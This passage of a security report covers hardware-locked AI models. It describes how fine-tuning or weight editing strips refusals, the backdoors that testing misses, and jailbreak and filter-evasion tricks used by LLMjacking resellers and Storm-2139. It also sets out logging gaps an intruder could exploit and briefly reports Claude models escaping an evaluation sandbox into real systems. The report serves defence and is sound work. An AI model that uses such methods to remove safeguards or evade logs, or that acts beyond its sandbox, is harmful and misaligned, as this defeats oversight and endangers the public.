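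An inference-only program does not prevent every change to the model. *Fool's Gold* (2026), a paper on defending open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download), describes methods that remove refusals by editing a model directly, without training. An intruder with control inside the TEE might therefore not need to train anything.

The second kind of program also loads adapters. An intruder only has to change a file or a setting, for example by gaining write access to the folder where the server looks for adapters, and the approved program still attests normally. Outsiders will have more trouble getting an adapter that fits the model. Training one ordinarily requires the readable weights, so they probably can't make one on their own machines unless the locked model closely resembles a published one. An insider has easier options, such as pointing the server at another customer's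 adapter or at one the owner has withdrawn.

With a hosted fine-tuning endpoint, an intruder needs only permission to submit a job. The vendor's own approved program does the training, so the intruder doesn't have to change any software. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) assumes an adversary who can upload a dataset and start the vendor's service but has no access to the model's parameters or the training pipeline. Someone with only a stolen login still has to pass the vendor's checks, but an intruder inside the system may be able to switch them off.

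An owner who needs fine-tuning can reduce the risk by keeping the training program separate from the inference program. Each program would have its own measurement, so the key-release log would record each time a machine unlocked the weights for training. The owner could require two people to approve each release for training, and let inference machines restart without that approval. However, training and inference machines couldn't share spare capacity as freely.

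### What fine-tuning does to refusals

By 2023, researchers had shown that fine-tuning on a handful of harmful examples could undo a model's safety training, and that even harmless fine-tuning could weaken it. More recent work finds the same weakness in newer models. *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs* (2026) reports that, after fine-tuning through OpenAI's service, GPT-4o answered 59% of harmful requests, GPT-4.1 70%, GPT-4.1 mini 55% and GPT-4.1 nano 82%. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, found in its own experiments that small models refused far less often after training on data that contained nothing harmful.

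The survey suggests that models that start with stronger safety training may keep more of their refusals. The four OpenAI results don't show a simple pattern by size. The smallest model did worst, but GPT-4.1 mini did better than the full GPT-4.1. Comparisons between papers are also unreliable. *Fool's Gold* points out that reports of such tests rarely state whether a model was using its step-by-step reasoning mode, even though the mode affects the result.

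None of these measurements comes from the strongest models of late 2026. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and developers may have made later models more resistant. That resistance may not protect a locked model, because an intruder on the inside may have more ways to train it than a customer of a hosted service. Weakened refusals also matter more in a capable model, because this kind of fine-tuning gives the user access to abilities the model already has. A model that can find and exploit new software flaws would be a serious threat even if it still refused half the time, whereas GPT-4.1 nano without refusals is a limited one.

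Attacks are also harder to detect because fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. A bank might do this by accident when it fine-tunes a model on its own customer-service records, so an owner who sees a drop in refusals knows that something needs fixing but can't conclude from the drop alone that someone attacked the model.

### Which strong models can customers fine-tune?

The large providers mostly offer fine-tuning of their smaller or older models, and OpenAI is closing its self-serve service. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* stated that the platform no longer accepted new users. At that time, OpenAI's *Model optimization* listed the GPT-4.1 family for supervised fine-tuning, in which a customer supplies examples of correct answers. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* listed only o4-mini for reinforcement fine-tuning, in which a grading program scores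 the model's answers. *Deprecations* scheduled o4-mini's shutdown for 23 October 2026.

OpenAI says the remaining customers can't start new fine-tuning jobs from 6 January 2027. Existing fine-tuned models will keep working until OpenAI retires their base models, which is scheduled for 14 January for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. OpenAI's schedule gives no reason for the closure, so it can't be assumed to be a response to the research on refusals.

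Google is expanding its fine-tuning service. In mid-2026, Google Cloud offered a preview of fine-tuning for Gemini 3.5 Flash and the smaller 3.1 Flash-Lite. On 20 November it made fine-tuning of Gemini 3.8 Flash generally available, according to its *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. The same notes announce several Gemini 4 models, including Carbon, which Google calls its frontier model, but do not include fine-tuning among the many features listed for them. Google also hosts fine-tuning of open models such as Llama 3.1, but a customer could download those and train them elsewhere.

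An outsider with a stolen customer login therefore has no obvious public way to fine-tune OpenAI's or Google's strongest models. The developers must have internal systems for training those models, and a login to one of those systems would be far more useful to an intruder. The situation could also change if customers who run locked models on their own premises start asking for versions adapted to their data.

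### Checking a provider's work with AFTUNE

A customer who pays for fine-tuning of a secret model can't inspect the result. The provider might skip half of the training or substitute a cheaper model, or one of its employees might slip in poisoned examples. Jin and colleagues designed a system called AFTUNE to let customers check for this. Running the whole job inside a TEE was impractical in their tests because it made training a small image model about 30 times slower, and larger language models didn't fit. AFTUNE instead trains on ordinary GPUs, keeps a record, and uses a TEE afterwards to check parts of it.

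1. The provider publishes a hash of the base model before it agrees to any particular job. The customer hashes their own training data.
2. The provider divides the job into a grid of blocks. A neural network is a stack of layers, and training is a series of steps, so one block might cover four neighbouring layers over eight steps.
3. During training, the provider records only what crosses the edges of each block. Between groups of layers, this means the numbers that pass forward through the network and the gradients that pass back. Between groups of steps, it means the weights and the optimiser's stored numbers.
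4. The GPUs hash these records in small pieces in parallel, the software combines the pieces into one hash per record, and the provider sends the hashes to the customer. The provider can no longer change a record without causing a mismatch.
5. After training has finished, the customer chooses some blocks to check. The provider couldn't have known which ones when it sent the hashes.
6. A TEE on the provider's side loads each chosen block, confirms that the records match their hashes, and repeats the calculation. It compares its results with the recorded ones, allowing for small rounding differences, and tells the customer whether the block passed. The customer never sees the weights.

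The blocks can be checked against each other because the output of one is the input of the next. The chain begins with the published hash of the base model and the customer's own data, neither of which the provider can alter afterwards.

Jin and colleagues measured the overhead on two language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B, with several block sizes. The storage figures are for 2,048 training examples.

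| Model and method | Extra training time | Records to store | Time to check one block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, full fine-tuning | 18–36% | 131–201 GB | 21–76 seconds |
| Qwen3-14B, full fine-tuning | 11–28% | 179–304 GB | 30–122 seconds |
| Llama-3.1-8B, LoRA | 16–17% | 115–118 GB | 34 seconds |
| Qwen3-14B, LoRA | 13–14% | 151–152 GB | 41 seconds |

Larger blocks gave the lower times and smaller records in full fine-tuning, but each one takes longer to check and has to fit in the TEE's memory, which was 16 gigabytes in these tests. The full fine-tuning figures are for a simpler optimiser than AdamW. With AdamW, the extra time for Llama at one block size rose from 21% to 33%. Longer jobs need more storage. At the same block size with the simpler optimiser, 100,000 examples would produce about seven terabytes of records.

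The customer saves work by checking only a sample of the blocks. If a provider has tampered with 100 blocks out of 1,000 and the customer checks ten at random, the chance that all ten are clean is about 35% (0.9^10), so the customer catches the tampering about 65% of the time. For Llama, checking 5% of the blocks would have a 99.3% chance of exposing a provider that skipped half the training steps. A small alteration is much harder to find. If someone changes a tenth of the model's parameters at a single step, a customer who checks half of all the blocks has only a 50% to 75% chance of noticing, depending on block size.

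AFTUNE can also check individual answers. Recording them slowed the two language models by 4% to 15%. A reliable check needs 32-bit arithmetic, because ordinary rounding errors in bfloat16, a 16-bit format, are about as large as some deliberate manipulations, and a customer can't reliably tell the two apart.

AFTUNE's main limitation for a locked model is that it lets a client check a provider, while the model's owner needs to catch an intruder. It would help with an intruder who tampers with a client's declared job, which is why Jin and colleagues include a compromised provider in their threat model. It would not catch an intruder who submits their own job through the endpoint as a client, because the provider would have run the job as specified and produced a complete set of valid records. It would also miss an intruder who runs a job outside AFTUNE, because there would be no records to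 sample.

Jin and colleagues also rely on deterrence, arguing that a single detection permanently destroys trust in the provider. That risk might restrain a company with contracts to lose, but an anonymous intruder who needs the altered model for a weekend has much less reason to care about it.

### Signed adapters, screened data and tests before release

A signature is the most direct defence against an unapproved adapter. The owner would sign each approved adapter with a private key, and the measured program would contain the matching public key and load only adapters with a valid signature. As with a built-in safety filter, an operator couldn't remove the check without failing attestation. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a comparable practice for software, in which builders sign the measurements of a program's container before it runs on Google's confidential machines.

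The signature should cover the base model, the system prompt and the required filters as well as the adapter file. Otherwise, someone could take an adapter that the owner tested behind a strict filter and run it without one. The signature should also expire, or the system should check a list of withdrawn adapters, so that an insider can't load an old version the owner no longer trusts. Signing adds little protection against an operator who holds the signing key, and none against an intruder who exploits the running server, because the intruder can bypass the check in memory.

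The owner still has to decide what to sign, and one approach is to screen the training data. Before a job starts on Azure, Microsoft scans the data for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm, and stops the job if the content exceeds a set severity. None of these categories is specifically about hacking. The larger problem is that the data may look innocent. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* concludes that content screening alone is unlikely to catch an attack that uses only harmless data. Stricter screening could also block legitimate jobs, such as training a content moderator on violent material. If a customer's data must stay secret from the model's owner, the screening program has to run inside the TEE.

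Testing the finished model is a better safeguard because it checks the behaviour the owner cares about. Microsoft says Azure runs simulated conversations with each tuned model before the customer can deploy it. OpenAI wrote in *GPT-4o fine-tuning* that it continuously ran automated safety tests on tuned models and monitored their use. The 2026 results on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 suggest that those tests were not enough, since the researchers trained the models through OpenAI's service and then queried them. The results don't show whether OpenAI would have noticed and withdrawn the models later.

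A useful test would give the model the same prohibited requests before and after tuning, including requests in areas the data screen doesn't cover, and compare the refusals. This test can still miss a backdoor, which is harmful behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a particular trigger. A tester who doesn't know the trigger is unlikely to find it by asking the model questions. Jin and colleagues give the example of a malicious employee who adds a backdoor to the training data and then removes the evidence.

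The test and the signature are more useful together. If the testing system signs only the exact adapter that passed, and the inference program loads only signed adapters, an intruder can't swap the file after the test. They would then have to get a harmful adapter past the test or take over the testing system, so the owner should protect that system as carefully as the key-release policy. Testing also delays every customer. A day's wait may be acceptable to a customer who updates an adapter once a quarter, but probably not to one who retrains it every night.

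## Which known incidents involved misuse without theft?

No public case appears to involve the misuse of a hardware-locked frontier model (one of the most capable models of its time). The closest incidents involve ordinary cloud accounts, clusters that anyone on the internet could reach, and devices that protect signing keys. In each, intruders used a valuable model, machine or key without stealing it, although some also stole passwords or money. The cases show how people get into the systems around a protected asset and how long they can stay there. They are a poor guide to how common such misuse is, because the public mostly hears about intruders who ran up a bill, talked to a journalist or caused obvious disruption.

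### Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026

Anthropic did not release its Claude Mythos Preview model to the public because it thought the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws could enable dangerous cyberattacks. Mozilla's chief technology officer said Mythos had found 271 flaws in the latest version of Firefox, according to TechRadar's *Mythos accessed by unauthorized users as Anthropic says 'We’re investigating'*. Anthropic gave about 40 technology firms access so they could fix such flaws before attackers exploited them, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to its advanced Mythos AI model*.

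On 21 April, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using Mythos without authorization. They reportedly got in on the day Anthropic announced the model, which was 7 April according to Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). Bloomberg relied on documents and one unnamed person. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), screenshots and a live demonstration supported that person's account, which makes it fairly strong evidence that the group could use the model but weaker evidence for how they got in.

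According to The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*, the group used the credentials of a member who worked for a contractor and had permission to evaluate Anthropic's models. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* reports that they guessed the model's web address. They based the guess on how Anthropic had named earlier models, and they knew this naming pattern partly from data that hackers had taken from Mercor, a startup that recruits people to give feedback on AI models.

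Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* traces the Mercor breach to a compromised version of LiteLLM, an open-source tool that companies use as a gateway to several providers' models. A hacking group called Lapsus$ used it to get into Mercor and allegedly took about four terabytes of data. If this is right, a compromised gateway tool at Mercor helped unauthorized users find Anthropic's restricted model without anyone having to break into Anthropic's own systems.

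Tom's Hardware reports that the contractor's employee gave colleagues access to the model, while the other articles describe the users as members of an online forum. Where the articles agree, they are mostly repeating Bloomberg, so this adds little confirmation.

The group's use of the model seems to have been harmless. According to Bloomberg's source, they built simple websites and avoided cybersecurity work. TechRadar reports that they only wanted to try the model out, while Tom's Hardware says they kept to simple tasks so that Anthropic wouldn't notice them. Both explanations could be true. Anthropic has not confirmed the source's claim that the group could also use other unreleased Anthropic models. All the reported activity consisted of sending prompts, which did not require any copy of the weights to leave Anthropic's control.

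It is unclear what harm the group could have done, because that depends on which safety filters applied to the contractor's access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three later incidents in which Claude models were running without cyber safeguards so that evaluators could test them. A mistake in a third party's evaluation environment gave those models internet access, and they got into real computer systems. No intruder was involved, but the incidents confirm that an outside evaluator's environment can hold a version of a model with fewer restrictions than the one customers use. A borrowed login to such an environment would be much more useful to an attacker than a stolen customer account.

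In April, Anthropic said that it was investigating "a report claiming unauthorized access" through a vendor's environment, and that it had no evidence of access beyond that environment. Its statement did not confirm the contractor's role, the use of Mercor's data or the size of the group.

The access lasted at least 14 days. According to Fortune (2026), the group had been using the model continuously and could still reach it when Bloomberg published its report. Jake Williams, a security expert quoted in IANS Research's *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026), took this to mean that Anthropic was failing to detect the access. That is the most likely explanation, since Anthropic's statement mentions a report rather than its own discovery, but it is still an inference. Companies sometimes watch an intruder for a while before cutting them off, although that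 would be a strange risk to take with this model.

Anthropic doesn't appear to have published the outcome of the investigation. Until it does, outsiders can't know when the access ended, how many people had it or whether it would have shown up in the logs.

This incident is closer to account abuse than to misuse in place, because the group seem to have relied on a contractor's permissions and did not take over the software around the model. A hardware lock would not have stopped them, because their requests would have arrived with a valid credential. Tying that credential to the contractor's device might have helped, because a copied login would not then have worked on another device. Having to guess the model's address only delays people who can already log in.

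### The resale of stolen access

Criminals have sold access to hosted models through other people's cloud accounts since at least 2024. The security company Sysdig described the practice that May and called it LLMjacking. In the case it investigated, attackers broke into a system running an outdated web framework, found cloud credentials, and tried to use Anthropic's Claude models at the account holder's expense. They had a script that could test stolen credentials against ten AI services. Sysdig also found signs of a reverse proxy, a server that passes buyers' requests through stolen accounts without giving the buyers the credentials.

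The buyers get answers from the model, and the weights stay in the provider's data centre. Sysdig estimated that such an attack could cost a victim more than $46,000 a day, and later raised the figure to more than $100,000 for a more expensive model. Both figures are what an attacker could spend if nobody intervened, and actual bills may be much smaller. In early 2025, Sysdig found a seller charging about $30 for a month's access, a low price that is possible because somebody else pays for the computing.

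Another security company, Permiso, looked at what the buyers were asking for. It had been helping organisations whose Amazon accounts attackers had hijacked, but none of those organisations had turned on prompt recording, so nobody could see how the attackers had used the models. Permiso therefore deliberately leaked one of its own keys with recording on. Over two days in 2024, it counted more than 75,000 successful requests. Almost all were sexual role-play, and some involved the abuse of children. Whoever ran the service used well-known tricks to make the models answer requests they would normally refuse.

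Neither company published how long discovery typically takes. A victim who doesn't record prompts may not notice the misuse until an unusually large bill arrives, possibly weeks later. Permiso noticed immediately, but only because it had set the trap.

In January 2026, Pillar Security described a similar business that used other people's own servers as well as their cloud accounts. Its decoy systems recorded about 35,000 attack sessions over several weeks, many aimed at inference servers left open to the internet without a login. The sellers offered access at a discount. This case is closer to that of a locked model on a customer's premises, because the victim runs the serving stack. But the attackers were looking for unprotected servers, and a company that has set up attestation and key release is less likely to leave its gateway open.

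### Microsoft's action over Azure OpenAI accounts

The best-documented case of resale involves Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service, through which customers use OpenAI's models. In December 2024, Microsoft sued ten unnamed people in a federal court in Virginia, accusing them of using stolen keys to access the service. Microsoft said it had discovered in July 2024 that somebody was using customers' keys to produce content that broke the service's rules. It has not said publicly when this began.

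According to the complaint, the defendants combined a reverse proxy with their own program, de3u, which let users generate images with OpenAI's DALL-E model. The program was also designed to get around some of the service's content filters. The court allowed Microsoft to seize a website central to the operation, and Microsoft says it cancelled the stolen credentials and added further protections.

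In February 2025, Microsoft named four of the alleged participants, who lived in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It described a network it calls Storm-2139, in which some members built the tools, others adapted and sold them, and the rest used them to make abusive images, including sexual images of celebrities. Microsoft said the group had collected customers' credentials from public sources. Microsoft is suing these people, so its account deserves some caution, especially on who did what. There is less reason to doubt that somebody used customers' keys, since Microsoft could see the use on its own service.

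The defendants could weaken the filters partly by changing what their own software sent, so they didn't need to control Microsoft's servers. The same approach could work against filters built into a locked model's measured program, because attestation doesn't cover prompts.

### The ShadowRay campaigns

ShadowRay is the closest of these cases to a hijacked orchestrator. The orchestrator Ray has a job-submission interface that requires no login by default, so anyone who can reach it can run code on the cluster. In March 2024, Oligo reported that attackers had been doing this since at least September 2023 on clusters whose owners had exposed them to the internet. Oligo found hundreds of compromised clusters and valued the machines involved at close to a billion dollars.

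Ray's developer, Anyscale, disputed that this was a flaw. It said Ray was designed to run the code that people gave it, and that owners should keep it on a protected network. Because the issue was officially disputed, some security scanners did not report it, and owners who relied on them had no warning.

Most of the attackers whose work Oligo could identify were mining cryptocurrency. They also had access to passwords, cloud credentials and keys for services such as OpenAI's, so these incidents involved theft, though not necessarily of a model. Oligo warned that someone with the same access could steal models or tamper with them during training, but it did not document a case of a frontier model being altered.

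In November 2025, Oligo described a second campaign, ShadowRay 2.0, in which attackers used compromised clusters to find and infect others. Oligo counted more than 230,000 Ray systems exposed to the internet, up from a few thousand at the time of the first report. The attackers limited how much processing power their mining software used and disguised it as ordinary system activity. Oligo thought the campaign might have begun in September 2024, more than a year earlier.

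A mining program on a locked cluster would fail attestation and get no decryption key, but it can use the processors without one. An intruder who wanted the model would use the same interface to start another copy of the approved program. The long delays in detection are discouraging because continuous mining should be among the easier forms of misuse to notice. It uses power and processing time all day, while someone asking a model for a few answers might need an hour.

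### The change to Grok's system prompt

Insiders can change a model's behaviour without any of this effort. On 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when people on the social network X asked it about unrelated topics such as baseball and software. The replies were public, so users noticed within hours.

xAI published an explanation the next day. It said that at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time, somebody had made an unauthorised change to the system prompt, telling Grok to give a particular response on a political subject. The change had bypassed the company's usual review. xAI didn't name the person or say whether it had disciplined anyone. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts, to stop employees from changing them without review, and to have staff watch Grok's answers around the clock. The promised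 restriction on employees suggests that an employee made the change, but xAI's statement didn't say so directly.

In a similar incident in February, users had found that Grok's instructions told it to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin said that an employee had made the change without asking anyone. Despite this warning, it was still possible to skip xAI's review three months later.

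Nobody stole or retrained Grok, so the case confirms that control of the system prompt is enough to alter a deployed model's answers. The change was also very clumsy. An instruction limited to one customer, or to questions about one company, would have produced few strange answers, and the people who received them might have had nothing to compare them with.

### What happened to DigiNotar's and Bybit's keys

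Signing keys have a longer history of misuse without theft than AI models do. A company that signs valuable documents or payments often keeps the secret key in a device that won't release it. The device signs whatever authorised software sends it, much as a TEE lets an approved program use decrypted weights without releasing them.

DigiNotar was a Dutch company that issued certificates, the signed files a web browser uses to check that a site is genuine. Intruders entered its network on 17 June 2011 and reached the servers that issued certificates. On 10 July they obtained a false certificate for Google's websites. Fox-IT, the security company that investigated, counted 531 false certificates. Somebody used the Google certificate to intercept traffic in Iran, where about 300,000 internet addresses encountered it.

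DigiNotar discovered the intrusion on 19 July, 32 days after it began. It cancelled the false certificates it could find, but missed the one for Google and told neither the public nor the browser makers. The case became public on 28 August after an Iranian user reported a browser warning about Gmail. Chrome showed the warning because DigiNotar wasn't on its built-in list of the certificate issuers Google used. Browser makers then stopped trusting DigiNotar altogether, and it went bankrupt in September.

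The intruders who broke into DigiNotar got their certificates by using the company's own issuing software, and Fox-IT's investigators did not report that they had copied a private key. DigiNotar kept its keys in hardware security modules, which are built to prevent copying. Staff had to insert a smartcard to activate a key, but DigiNotar could supply almost no records of when they had done so. Anyone who controlled the servers could sign with an active key, so the smartcard protected the company only while the key was inactive. Fox-IT also found that the intruders had tampered with logs, and it could not be certain that it had identified every false certificate. Browser makers later pushed for public records of certificates, known as Certificate Transparency, partly in response to this case.

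Attackers stole about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit on 21 February 2025, although several people had to approve each transfer from the wallet involved. The approvers used a web application from a company called Safe. Sygnia and Verichains, security companies hired by Bybit, found that attackers had altered the application's code on 19 February so that it treated Bybit's wallet differently from everyone else's. Safe said the attackers got in through a developer's compromised computer. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea.

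Two days later, Bybit's signers opened what looked like a routine transfer. The application showed them the details they expected but sent their signing devices a different transaction that gave the attackers control of the wallet, and the signers approved it. About two minutes after the theft, the attackers restored the original code. Bybit noticed the money was gone and announced the loss the same day.

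Sygnia found no sign that the attackers had compromised Bybit's own systems, and the theft did not require extracting a private key. The signing devices worked as designed and produced valid signatures. Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, who gave the last signature, said he had not fully checked the transaction on his device, which displayed it in a hard-to-read form.

Bybit had what many companies would consider a strong control, but it failed because the separate approvers all depended on the same web page. Two-person approval of a key-release policy can fail the same way. If both engineers read a new measurement from the same dashboard, an intruder who controls the dashboard can get both signatures for an altered program. Each approver should instead check the measurement from their own build against the one their signing device displays. The device must show the measurement in a form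 they can compare, or they will be unable to check what they are signing, as Zhou was.

The DigiNotar incident shows that an intruder can use a key at any time if it stays active between approvals. This supports the earlier advice to keep a key service offline except when a machine needs the weights.

Keys are an imperfect comparison for models because misuse of a model may leave no evidence that outsiders can see. A false certificate has to be shown to somebody's browser, and a stolen payment appears on a public ledger, but an intruder can keep a model's answers to themselves.

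### Outsiders, contractors and employees

The table gives the time between the start of the misuse and its discovery where the public record allows it.

| Case | Who gained access | What stayed in place | How it came to light | Time to discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Forum members using a contractor's login (anonymous source) | Model weights | A news report | At least 14 days, if Anthropic had not already noticed |
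| Azure OpenAI | Outsiders with customers' keys (Microsoft's allegation) | Model weights | Microsoft saw prohibited content | Not public |
| ShadowRay, first campaign | Outsiders, through an interface with no login | The clusters; attackers took credentials | Oligo's research | About seven months |
| Grok | Probably an employee | Model weights | Users saw strange replies | Hours |
| DigiNotar | Outsiders who reached the issuing servers | Signing keys, as far as Fox-IT could tell | Internal discovery, then a browser warning | 32 days internally; 72 days publicly |
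| Bybit | Outsiders who altered a supplier's application | Signing keys | The money was missing | Same day as the theft, two days after the code change |

The outsiders needed a stolen credential, an open interface or a weak supplier to get in. Most of them then made money through large-scale activity, such as reselling access or mining cryptocurrency. Activity on that scale makes an intruder easier to find, although it didn't lead to a quick discovery in the ShadowRay case.

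A contractor already has permission to use the model, and the misuse may consist only of sharing that access. The owner has less control over the contractor's staff and computers than over its own, and may not know who is supposed to be using an account on a given day. If the Mythos reports are accurate, the group's light use of the model looked enough like an evaluator's ordinary work to continue for two weeks. The owner could restrict each evaluator's access to named people, particular devices and a fixed period. It most needs these limits for contractors who bring in temporary staff at short notice, though the limits would inconvenience those contractors.

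Employees can do more than outsiders with less effort, because the changes they make to misuse a model are the same kind they make in their normal work. Somebody at an AI company edits a system prompt most weeks, for example. The defence is software that blocks unreviewed changes, since employees in a hurry can skip a rule requiring review.

These groups also overlap. Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing warns that people might seek jobs there under false identities and that outsiders might pressure employees to share sensitive data, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The filing describes these as risks, not as past events. An outsider who gets hired has an employee's access from the first day, so checks designed to keep strangers out no longer apply.

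None of the cases in the table involves an operator misusing a model on its own machines. That is a serious gap, because a locked model on a customer's premises creates that situation. Several of the signs that exposed these incidents would be missing there. The operator would expect its own electricity bill, its staff would have no reason to report strange answers they had asked for, and the model's owner might see only that a machine had requested its key and passed attestation.

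## What can logs show, and who can alter them?

Organisations hit by intruders often lacked the records they needed to work out what had happened. Permiso's clients could not see what attackers had asked their models, and DigiNotar had almost no record of when its staff activated a signing key. The operator of a locked model can do better by keeping five kinds of log, but the person best placed to misuse a part of the system can often alter that part's log too.

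| Log | What it records | Misuse it could reveal | Who could suppress or falsify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | The credential, time and size of each call, and sometimes the text | A stolen or overused credential; prohibited prompts, if the log includes text | A gateway administrator, or anyone who can reach the model without using the gateway |
| Administrator | Logins to machines; changes to permissions, filters and system prompts | An unreviewed change like the one to Grok's instructions; someone switching off another log | Whoever runs the logging system |
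| Job | Which program ran on which machines, when and for whom | Extra copies of the model; unapproved fine-tuning | An orchestrator administrator, who could delete a job or mislabel it |
| Key-release | Each machine that requested the key, its attestation and the decision | A model unlocked at an odd time, on an unexpected machine or under an unfamiliar measurement | An administrator of the key-release authority |
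| Software-release | The source, hash and approvers of each new version | An altered program that skipped review | A build administrator, or approvers who sign without checking |

A request log shows which credential was used, but someone other than its owner may have used it. A key-release log records nothing after the model becomes usable. These gaps matter less if different people control the logs and someone compares them. At a small site, one engineer may run the gateway, the orchestrator and the logging system, and could alter their records to match.

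### An unapproved job at night

Suppose a bank runs a locked model in its own data centre. At 02:10, someone logs in with an engineer's valid credential and starts an extra copy of the approved program on a spare machine. The copy runs until 04:40. The machine passes attestation whether the engineer did this or someone else stole the credential.

| Record | What an approved job would leave | What this job leaves |
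|---|---|---|
| Change approvals | A ticket naming the job, machine and hours | Nothing |
| Staff rota | The engineer on duty | The engineer off duty |
| Administrator log | A login shortly before the job | A login at 02:10 |
| Job log | One extra copy, with its ticket number | One extra copy, with no ticket number |
| Key-release log | One release to that machine | One release, at 02:14 |
| Software-release log | An approved version with the same measurement | The same |
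| Gateway's request log | The requests sent to that copy | Nothing |
| Inference server's token count | About as many tokens as the gateway's requests would produce | 600,000 tokens with no matching requests |

Two mismatches should raise an alarm. The key release at 02:14 has no matching ticket, which software could detect within minutes. The 600,000 tokens have no matching requests, which suggests that somebody used the model without going through the gateway. The hour is weaker evidence, because banks run many legitimate jobs at night.

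Deleting the entry in the job log would not help the intruder much, because the key release would then match neither a ticket nor a job. They would also have to alter the key-release log, which someone else should control. If they used a copy of the model that was already running, there would be no new job or key release, and the token count might be the only warning. If they had obtained a ticket by describing the job falsely, most of the records would match. Preventing that depends on whether whoever approves the ticket asks what the job is for.

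The comparison also produces false alarms, because machines that crash request the key again when they restart. Unless the orchestrator records each restart and links it to an approved job, staff will get an alarm for every crash and may start ignoring the alarms.

A mismatch between bills and logs can be innocent. In *Bedrock Mantle Endpoint Activity Missing from CloudWatch Model Invocation Logs*, a question on an AWS support forum, a customer reported that model use was appearing on the bill while the logs of prompts and answers stayed empty. The logs were empty because this kind of logging doesn't capture calls through the endpoint (the web address that receives requests) the customer was using, according to AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3*. An intruder's calls through the same endpoint would also have appeared on the bill but not in those logs.

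### Hash chains and Merkle trees

Comparing logs helps little if someone can rewrite them undetected. A tamper-evident log uses hashes to prevent this. In a hash chain, each entry includes the hash of the one before it. If someone alters an old entry, its hash no longer matches the copy in the next entry, so they have to rewrite every later entry too to hide the change.

AWS uses a chain of this kind in CloudTrail, its service for recording activity in customers' accounts. According to AWS's *Validating CloudTrail log file integrity*, the service hashes every log file it delivers. Every hour it also produces a signed digest containing that hour's hashes and the previous digest's signature. The customer's administrators don't have the signing key, so they can't forge a digest, and if they delete a log file, a check will show that it is missing. AWS's *Enabling log file integrity validation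 for CloudTrail* describes the feature as on by default for new trails (ongoing log deliveries) created in the web console. But customers have to run the check themselves, and those who don't won't notice the missing file.

A chain is a slow way to prove that one particular entry is in a log, because the verifier may have to work through every later entry. A Merkle tree is much faster. The software hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, then hashes those results in pairs, and continues until one hash, the root, is left. With eight entries, a verifier who wants to check entry 3 needs three other hashes:

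- the hash of entry 4
- the combined hash of entries 1 and 2
- the combined hash of entries 5 to 8

The verifier hashes entry 3, combines it in order with the hashes in the proof, and checks that the result equals the root. Doubling the size of the log adds one hash to the proof. Since 2^30 is about 1.07 billion, proving that one entry is in a log of a billion takes about 30 hashes, or 960 bytes at 32 bytes each. Another short proof can show that today's log still contains all of yesterday's entries in the same order.

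### Outside witnesses and Certificate Transparency

These proofs work only if the verifier has the right root. An operator who runs the log alone could remove an entry, rebuild the tree and present the new root as the original. They could also show different roots to different people. An outside witness makes both harder by keeping the latest root and signing a new one only after checking that the new log extends the old one.

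A witness needs only the root and a short proof, so it never sees a prompt. The operator of a locked model could send a root every hour to the model's owner and to an organisation independent of both. The operator could then rewrite only the entries made since the last root without being caught. Using several witnesses reduces the risk from any one that is careless or colludes with the operator.

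Certificate Transparency, the system of public certificate logs that followed the DigiNotar case, has used Merkle trees at large scale for years. A company that issues a certificate submits it to logs run by several organisations. Each log's operator returns a signed receipt promising to add the certificate within a set time, traditionally 24 hours. Chrome and Safari reject new public certificates without these receipts. Website owners can search the logs for certificates they never requested.

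In September 2015, Google used these logs to discover that Thawte, a certificate business owned by Symantec, had issued a certificate for google.com without Google's permission. Symantec attributed it to internal testing and at first reported 23 such test certificates. Google found more after searching the logs for a few minutes, and Symantec's next count added more than 2,600, most of them for unregistered domains. This is an encouraging precedent for locked models, because the logs exposed misuse of a signing key by staff who were authorised to use it.

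In 2021, a single flipped bit, probably caused by a hardware error, corrupted an entry in one of DigiCert's certificate logs. Repairing the log would have made it inconsistent with its published root, so it had to stop accepting certificates. Anyone who builds this kind of log for a model needs a plan for replacing it.

Certificate Transparency works because a certificate is nearly useless without a receipt from a log. Two of a locked model's logs could follow the same rule. The key-release policy could reject any program whose measurement is missing from the software-release log, and the measured program could reject any key without a receipt from the key-release log. This would make it hard for an administrator to secretly approve an altered program.

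A model can answer a prompt that nobody records, and a tamper-evident log can only reveal changes to what was recorded. If an intruder reaches the inference server without using the gateway, the gateway's log will pass every check but contain nothing about them. Recording requests inside the trusted execution environment (TEE) would narrow this gap, but someone who has exploited the program there may be able to stop the recording. Hashing also doesn't detect entries that were false when written, such as a job with a misleading label.

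### What cloud providers record by default

Amazon Bedrock, which gives AWS customers access to models from Anthropic and other developers, logs different activity depending on the endpoint. CloudTrail records ordinary inference calls to the bedrock-runtime endpoint by default, according to AWS's *Monitor Amazon Bedrock API calls using CloudTrail*. At the bedrock-mantle endpoint, it records the creation of fine-tuning jobs by default, but customers have to turn on inference logging and pay for it, according to AWS's *Monitor bedrock-mantle API calls using CloudTrail*. Under the default settings, CloudTrail would therefore record someone fine-tuning a model through bedrock-mantle but not that person's inference calls to the model through the same endpoint.

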